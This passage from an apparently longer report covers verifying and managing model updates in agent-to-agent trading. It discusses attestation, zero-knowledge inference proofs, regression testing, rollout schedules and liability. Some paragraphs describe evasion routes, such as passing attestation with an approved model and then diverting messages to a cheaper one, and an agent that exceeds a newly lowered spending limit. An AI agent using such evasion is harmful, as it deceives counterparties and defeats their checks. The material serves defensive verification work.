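| Huang, June 2025 | Hash or identifier | No separate claim | Possible | Expired in December 2025 |
| Messous and colleagues, February 2026 | Name and hash | Possible later addition | Available | Past its expiry date of 27 August |
| Tsyrulnikov, March 2026 | Name, version and hash | No separate hash | Optional | Revised in July, valid to 6 January 2027 |
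| Damodaran, April 2026 | Proof about a configuration hash | No separate field | Required | Past its expiry date of 7 October |

The datatracker, the IETF's public index of drafts, lists Huang's draft as expired and archived. The Messous and Damodaran drafts don't seem to have any newer revisions. A company could still implement any of these formats, but it would have to persuade its trading partners to do the same.

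### Proving the computation itself

Cryptography can provide evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a chip manufacturer. The prover has to show that a model with a known fingerprint produced a given reply from a given prompt. It records the intermediate numbers in the computation and commits to the record with a hash, so it can't change them later. It then answers random mathematical questions about the numbers, and a false record would almost certainly fail this test. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights or other secrets is called a zero-knowledge proof.

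Such proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and an estimated 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole reply at once.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the model and length. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and has proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The table compares these with other measurements from 2026.

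| Method and model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B, sampled checks | 450 seconds | 8 MiB |

These times aren't directly comparable, since the systems prove different things on different hardware. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a text. *NanoZK* (2026) proves small models one layer at a time. Its proofs are under 4 KB for each part of a layer, but proving the attention part takes longer as models get wider.

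A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents and takes a minute and a half, which would hardly matter for a weekly order of about $1,000. But an agent that makes 2,000 trades a day, each with one 4,096-token reply, would spend $128 a day, keep more than two GPUs busy and send its partner about 263 GiB of proofs daily.

Its partner could instead ask for proof of one reply in fifty, chosen at random after the reply arrives. The cost would fall to $2.56 a day. Since an update usually affects every later reply, the partner would still notice it after 50 trades on average, or 36 minutes. Spot checks would work less well for a fault that affects only a few replies.

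A bigger drawback than Sable's price is that it proves the use of an integer version of the model, not the original. It uses integers because ordinary floating-point results aren't exactly repeatable. At 13.7% of positions in a standard text, the top-ranked next token differed between the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original. A supplier that adopted Sable would therefore first have to switch its agent to a slightly different model.

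*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding errors. By default, its guarantee covers only replies in which at least half of the computation is wrong. If exactly half is wrong, each sample has a one in two chance of missing the problem, so the chance that all 105 samples miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. Catching a reply in which a tenth of the computation is wrong takes 691 samples instead of 105, which makes proving about 6.6 times as much work.

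Replacing the whole model would make nearly all the computation wrong, so the default should catch most silent updates at the model layer. Song's fastest version has not yet been fully proven to reveal nothing about the weights, and the method doesn't check whether what outside tools return is true.

The supplier could use these proofs to check its model provider, but the buyer would still have to trust the supplier or an auditor. Checking a proof requires seeing the request sent to the model, and the supplier's requests include its secret pricing rules. Song's design can hide the provider's own prompts, but not the requests that its customer, here the supplier, sends.

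### Cheaper checks

*DiFR* compares a reply with what a trusted copy of the model produces from the same random seed. Rounding can make the two differ even when the model is the same, but a different model should cause mismatches much more often. The check takes roughly one extra run of the model, far less computation than a full proof. Unlike the black-box tests for API customers, it requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song points out that customers of closed models never have all of these, and a counterparty has even less.

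Other methods check the model's internal values. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all these values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the ones along a path through the network. Checking the proof takes 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. But a path covers only a small part of the computation, and the proof reveals the weights along it, which the provider of a closed model may want to keep secret.

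The hosting company Replicate already uses a simpler safeguard. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A supplier that records the hash when it tests a model can call the same version months later. Replicate could change the contents under the same identifier only by breaking its own rule. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other fifteen companies they examined, and they regard Replicate's system as proof that fixed versions are practical.

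This costs customers almost nothing, but they still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. The buyer would also have to trust the supplier to report the right hash. The system works well against accidental updates, where nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the model hasn't changed, not that it behaves well. If the old model inflated its prices, the buyer's agent will get a match every week and keep overpaying.

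A hash mismatch doesn't show that anything important has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes its hash as completely as rewriting the pricing rules. If the buyer's agent stops trading after every mismatch, the supplier has a reason to leave mistakes and even security flaws unfixed. The buyer's agent would do better to ask a few questions when the hash changes.

Some changes to an agent don't affect the hash. Tsyrulnikov warns that the hash identifies the model's files, but the server may reduce their precision after loading them or use a smaller model to draft replies. The program may also leave the agent's memory and outside tools out of the hash. If the stock database starts showing false shortages, the agent will quote higher prices even though its model hasn't changed.

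One response is to attest an agent's conduct as well as its code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, which attests that the observed actions of agents on shared supercomputers stay within limits set by their authorised jobs. In the parts trade, this approach could attest that a supplier's agent follows the earlier rule against sudden price rises, whichever model it runs.

A dishonest supplier could pass the handshake with the approved model and then send the buyer's messages to a cheaper one. The signing key prevents this if the buyer checks the signature on every reply, because the cheaper model has no access to the key. But if the approved program can contact outside services, it could pass each offer to another model and sign the answer, and every hash would still match. The buyer should therefore approve only programs that restrict where the agent can connect, although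 this also limits what the agent can do.

Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong agent. The IETF's *Session-Bound Agent Identity* (2026), another draft, addresses cases where someone diverts valid proofs to a different service, agent or task. For example, an attestation from the supplier's customer-service agent should not let its sales agent accept an order.

The biggest practical obstacle is that many agents use closed models through an API. The supplier's TEE then contains only the harness and the prompt, whose hashes stay the same when the provider points the alias at a new snapshot. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that TEEs suit agents that run open models locally. For agents that use an API, the provider would have to modify its serving systems, which the paper considers infeasible for most large services.

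Messous and colleagues suggest that such an agent give a model name, which the checker matches to an endorsement from the provider. If the provider endorses only the name, the buyer again has to trust the provider. FlashProve shows that at least one closed provider, Anthropic, is working on stronger evidence, though it demonstrated the method on Meta's open model, not on Claude.

Even with the provider's help, the buyer has to trust the hardware, because a flaw in the TEE could let someone forge the evidence. Song also objects that the method ties providers to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

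### Proving approval without naming the version

A large buyer could make attestation a condition of doing business and so learn which models all its suppliers use. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) calls this sort of pressure a "coercive use" of attestation. A supplier could instead prove that its model is on an approved list without revealing which entry it is.

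A TEE makes it fairly simple to prove that an agent runs an approved model without revealing which one. An auditor publishes a list of approved hashes, and the inspected program checks its model against the list. If the model is on it, the program signs the answer "approved" and leaves out the hash. The buyer already relies on the program to report hashes accurately, so accepting this answer requires no additional trust.

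A zero-knowledge proof can do the same without the program having to report the result. In Damodaran's prototype, a proof took about 187 milliseconds to make and less than 5 to check, and was smaller than 300 bytes. It took much less computing than Sable's because it didn't cover the model's computation, so by itself it wouldn't prove that the enrolled model wrote the reply.

The system prompt needs similar protection. If the buyer knows the supplier's standard prompt except for the lowest price, it could insert every whole-dollar price from $1 to $2,000, hash each version and see which one matches in well under a second. Tsyrulnikov describes the same risk for short requests and suggests adding a secret random value before hashing. The supplier would have to reuse that value each week, or the hash would change even when the prompt hadn't.

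However, checking only that a model is approved wouldn't reveal a silent update if the old and new models are both on the list. For example, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 could both pass a safety audit, even though they cooperated at very different rates in Affonso's games.

The program could solve this by adding a tag computed from the model's hash, the buyer's name and a secret kept inside the TEE. The tag would change if and only if the model did, so the buyer could detect a change without learning what the new model was. Each buyer would get a different tag, so two buyers couldn't compare tags to find out whether a supplier had given them the same model. The list of approved models would also have to be reasonably long, since a buyer can easily guess which of three models an agent uses.

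## Updating an agent without breaking its standing arrangements

Suppose the provider announces on 1 January that it will retire the snapshot behind the parts supplier's agent on 1 July. The supplier has 50 customers, and each customer's agent orders once a week. The supplier can't keep the old model, but it can choose the next one, test it and decide which customers move to it first.

| Weeks | Step | Who can act |
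|---|---|---|
| 0 | Retirement notice | The provider, which sets the date |
| 1–5 | Tests of the new model on its own | The supplier |
| 6–7 | Tests against other agents | The supplier, with any help that buyers offer |
| 8 | Notice to all customers | The supplier. Buyers can object or ask for a later date |
| 9–20 | Trial with five customers | The supplier and those five buyers |
| 21–25 | Move of the other 45 | The supplier and each buyer |
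| 26 | Shutdown of the old snapshot | The provider |

With an alias, the supplier might have no time for any of these steps.

Researchers have measured how test results change between model versions. None of the studies below tested the later steps between real companies, so the case for those steps rests on published guidance and invented examples.

### Testing the new model

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that a deployer treat a new model like any other change to software it depends on. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of rules for the model's behaviour with measurable limits. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the limits and holds the update for review if any group fails to meet them.

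Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON every time and commit no security violations. Each requirement has its own limit, so better database code can't hide broken JSON. The parts supplier's contract might require its agent to use valid fields in every order confirmation, keep reading "12" as boxes, and never refuse a lawful order for solvent.

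Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain it.

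A much larger experiment, reported in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), shows that an average can hide large changes on individual questions. Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points.

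| Upgrade | Test | Average score, in points | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

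In each comparison, including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol, results changed on between 12% and 24% of questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so the share would probably be lower for routine parts orders.

The drop in instruction following with Sol came almost entirely from formatting. When the scoring ignored small differences in layout, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. Those differences could still make a buyer's order system reject a message.

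Running each test once is not enough. Across nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 cases where the answers to a question had reliably worsened. When they took one random answer from each version, the answer went from right to wrong in only 87 of these cases. It went from right to wrong in another 88 cases where the full set of answers did not confirm a decline. A supplier that ran each test once would therefore miss more than half of the real regressions, and about half of its alarms would be unconfirmed.

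Random variation also makes a limit of 100% hard to apply. A model that formats 99.9% of confirmations correctly has only a 61% chance of passing 500 tests without an error. Even a perfect run of 500 shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%. Chishti and colleagues list how to choose limits among the problems they haven't solved.

The supplier should keep the same tests for later changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the provider, model, prompt or document search changes. These tests check for broken rules rather than different wording. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a similar check that new versions of self-revising agents must pass, which counts both the cases a new version fixes and the cases it breaks.

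Sometimes the software around the model has to change too. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers of software-engineering agents reported that a new model could make their workarounds for the old one's weaknesses unnecessary. Suppose the supplier's harness asks the model to check every quantity twice because the old model often miscounted. A new model might take the second request as a hint that its first answer was wrong, and change a correct count. The supplier could remove the workaround, but it should test the removal and the new model separately, or it won't know which change caused a problem.

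A gate can stop an update only if the deployer can refuse it. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a stricter rule for banks, whose providers may change a model without asking. As soon as the bank detects a new version, it suspends the agent, discards its record of the agent's normal reasoning and tests the agent again from the beginning. An edit to the system prompt also triggers new tests. If the parts supplier did this and testing took a week, its staff would have to handle 50 orders by hand.

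### Failures that appear only between agents

Suppose the supplier's old agent shipped orders immediately, but its new one waits for a confirmation first. The buyer is also planning an update. Its current agent confirms every order at once, but the new one confirms only after it receives a shipping notice.

| | Buyer's old agent | Buyer's new agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's old agent** | Works | Works |
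| **Supplier's new agent** | Works | Both wait forever |

Each company could test its new agent against the other's current one and find nothing wrong, because the orders would stop only after both had updated. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the general problem that agents can pass their own tests and still fail together, because no test included the other agents' behaviour.

Better models don't reliably solve this. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for systems with several agents, found that stronger models didn't consistently make those systems more accurate. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system over many rounds, starting with a few agents in a sandbox. They warn that the number of possible states grows very quickly as agents are added, and that the same starting point can lead to different results. The supplier can't test every combination of versions that its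 50 customers might run.

### A small interaction test

The supplier can still run a useful test with its own records, but the test needs two parts because replaying whole conversations won't work. The customer's recorded replies stop making sense as soon as the new model says something different.

In one part, both versions receive the same recorded conversations, each cut off after a chosen message, and the supplier compares what they do next. Twenty conversations end with an ambiguous message, such as "12, as usual", whose meaning later became clear. Another twenty end just after the customer has behaved badly, such as by inflating a forecast. Each version responds to each conversation ten times.

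In the other part, both versions negotiate with 20 simple programs that imitate real customers. Each program's highest price, first offer and usual concessions come from one customer's records. Some also copy known habits, such as ending the bargaining when the supplier writes "the best I can do". Each version negotiates ten times with each program, using the same stock, prompt and memory.

| Measure | What the supplier counts | Example limit |
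|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Negotiations that end in a deal, where a deal was possible | A fall of 5 points |
| Price | Average difference between versions for the same customer | 2% in either direction |
| Forgiveness | Cooperative replies after bad behaviour | 10 points in either direction |
| Misread messages | Replies that get the known meaning wrong | No increase on agreed conventions |

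With 200 negotiations for each version, the limit on the agreement rate would wrongly reject an unchanged agent about one time in twenty and detect a drop in that rate from 90% to 80% about nine times in ten. These figures assume that the negotiations are independent, which isn't quite true when the same 20 programs appear repeatedly, so adding programs would help more than adding repeats. The whole test takes 1,200 conversations, or $60 at an assumed five cents each.

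The price limit applies in both directions because the supplier may be tempted to approve a model that charges more, which a buyer would see as breaking the arrangement. Too much forgiveness can also be a problem if customers learn that they can inflate their forecasts without consequence.

The test can't show how real customers will adapt over several months, and the programs copy only habits the supplier already knows about. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, including copies of one's own agent. They consider this less reliable than a joint test with the other companies' real agents.

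### Moving customers to the new version

The trial in the schedule covers five customers for twelve weeks, or 60 orders. If the new model mishandles 5% of orders, the chance of at least one mistake is 95% over the full trial but only 64% over the first four weeks. Volunteers may have staff who watch their orders closely and correct small problems without reporting them, so the supplier should ask about these corrections. During the trial, the supplier has to run both versions and track which customers have each one.

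Each customer needs notice before the supplier switches it to the new agent. The supplier can reduce the temptation to defect in the last round with the old model by promising that the new agent will keep the customer's record and honour existing agreements. Notice also takes some of the customers' time.

A buyer might ask the supplier to keep the old version until their contract ends. This preserves the habits the two agents have built up, but the supplier can agree only if the contract ends before the provider's shutdown date or if the supplier runs its own copy of the model. A supplier with 50 contracts that end in different months might have to maintain several versions at once.

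Keeping an old version also delays security fixes. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) offers a simple way to price such choices. The total is the cost of computing, retries and human review, plus the probability of each failure multiplied by the loss it would cause.

Suppose the new model fixes a security flaw but has a 10% chance of using the misleading phrase from the earlier example, which cost a buyer $110 an order for eight orders. Moving all 50 customers at once carries an expected loss of $4,400. Moving five first reduces this to $440 if the trial catches the misleading phrase, a saving of $3,960. Over twelve weeks that is $330 a week, so the trial is worthwhile only if leaving the security flaw in place costs less than that. Abbas and colleagues would not put a price on severe harms, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data, but would limit their probability directly.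 A security flaw that risks such harm could justify skipping the trial. The supplier may also be able to block the flaw with a filter while it tests the model, although a new filter can change the agent's behaviour too.

When a customer switches models, the two agents should confirm their conventions before the next order. The supplier's agent can state that "12" means boxes, that a price is final only when marked as final, and that silence doesn't mean consent. This takes a few messages but doesn't prove that the new model will follow these conventions, so it is also useful for both agents to restate the terms before each commitment, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

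The buyer can protect itself by temporarily lowering its agent's spending limit. If the usual limit is $5,000 an order, the buyer might require a person to approve anything above $1,500 for the first eight orders, though larger orders would then take longer. The agent must also check the limit at the moment it commits. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent, having checked its authority only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit.

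The supplier also needs to be able to return to the old version. In this schedule, that version becomes unavailable in week 26, so a customer that switches in week 25 has only a week to go back. Starting the tests a month late would use up most of the time for moving customers safely. Going back is another change for the buyer, whose agent may already have adapted to the new model. The supplier should announce the return like any other update and check what the new model has written in the agent's memory.

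The supplier could instead send only risky cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to predict which questions a new version would get wrong after the old one got them right. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often for harder mathematics and code. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, so the study used only small open models. The buyer would also have to deal with two versions at once, as with a router.

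### What remains possible in each governance tier

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers by the rules all their operators share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. In open environments, there is no central authority, and an agent may know nothing reliable about its counterparties.

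| Measure | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one's own new version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test with the real counterparties | Yes | If the rules provide for it | Usually only simulated ones |
| Get notice of another agent's update | Through internal procedures | If the rules require it | Only if the other side volunteers it |
| Limit spending | For every agent | For one's own agents, plus any shared limits | For one's own agents |
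| Undo a deal | Usually | Within an agreed period | By consent or legal action |
| Restore an old version | For every agent, while it is available | For one's own agents | For one's own agents |

If the supplier's sales agent deals only with the supplier's warehouse agent, the supplier can test the two together and stop both if something goes wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated this kind of control with 17 agents. When one agent failed its test, the system blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. Such a system can't block a customer's agent. Even when one organisation runs all the agents, the provider can still change the model.

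A company can misjudge which tier it is in. It may build a sales agent for human customers and treat the system as its own, but once a customer sends an agent instead, the company no longer controls every agent involved.

A federation can replace some of this lost control with rules. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory joint tests in a shared sandbox, shared incident reports, and a waiting period before deals become final. The waiting period gives people time to catch a bad order, but it also delays orders that have nothing wrong with them. Members can also agree on conditions for configuring their agents. The framework's selected controls don't include notice of model updates, so a federation would have to add that itself.

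In an open environment, the buyer should assume that any counterparty may be hostile or may have changed. It can set low limits for strangers, restrict what its agent can do, and stop trading when something looks wrong. These precautions reduce the harm from an unexpected update, but they also rule out some of the flexible arrangements that make a long relationship valuable.

Tests go out of date in every tier. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a few other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same places and use different strategies. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the tests regularly and also comparing the agent with its earlier behaviour, a comparison that doesn't depend on how the market has changed.

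### Who pays when an update causes a bad deal

Companies generally can't escape a deal by blaming their software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible because its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip.

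The closest case to a bad deal between agents may be *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and overlooked some necessary changes to its systems. As a result, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, but the court ruled that this broke its contract with B2C2, which made completed trades irreversible.

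Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. The court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, since the program always did the same thing in the same situation. The argument failed because he had not known that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake. This approach would be awkward to apply to language models, whose replies can vary even in the same situation. After a silent update, the person who set up an agent may not know which model is making the agent's deals.

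None of these authorities concerns a model update, but they suggest different results for the two mistakes in the parts trade. If the supplier's new model ships twelve parts instead of twelve boxes, the buyer has a strong case, because US sales law interprets unclear terms by looking at how the parties acted in earlier transactions (their "course of dealing"), and months of orders support the buyer's reading. If the buyer's agent accepts a clearly stated price of $1,150 because it misunderstands a polite phrase, the buyer will probably have to pay.

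The supplier may then try to recover its loss from the model provider. Commercial API terms typically disclaim responsibility for a model's output and cap the provider's liability, often at about a year's fees. A supplier that pays $2,000 a year for its model and loses $40,000 on a bad order might therefore recover at most $2,000. The buyer usually has no contract with the provider.

The two companies can agree in advance who bears the loss. Reid and colleagues list liability and dispute resolution among the terms a federation can set, but leave the legal details to lawyers. A sensible clause might make each company responsible for losses caused by changes to its own agent, including changes its provider makes to the model. The supplier didn't choose the provider's update, but it chose the provider and can pin or test the model, while the buyer can do neither. Lawyers and economists often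 favour assigning a loss to whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost.

The clause should also give the buyer a reason to watch for problems. It could limit the supplier's liability to the first few orders after a notice, or exclude losses that continue after the buyer has spotted the problem. The limit would not apply if the supplier gave no notice, so the supplier would risk greater liability by not disclosing an update.

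When both agents have changed, as when each waits for the other, there may be no single mistake to blame. The companies could agree to split the resulting losses equally, which would at least save them from arguing about whose update came first.
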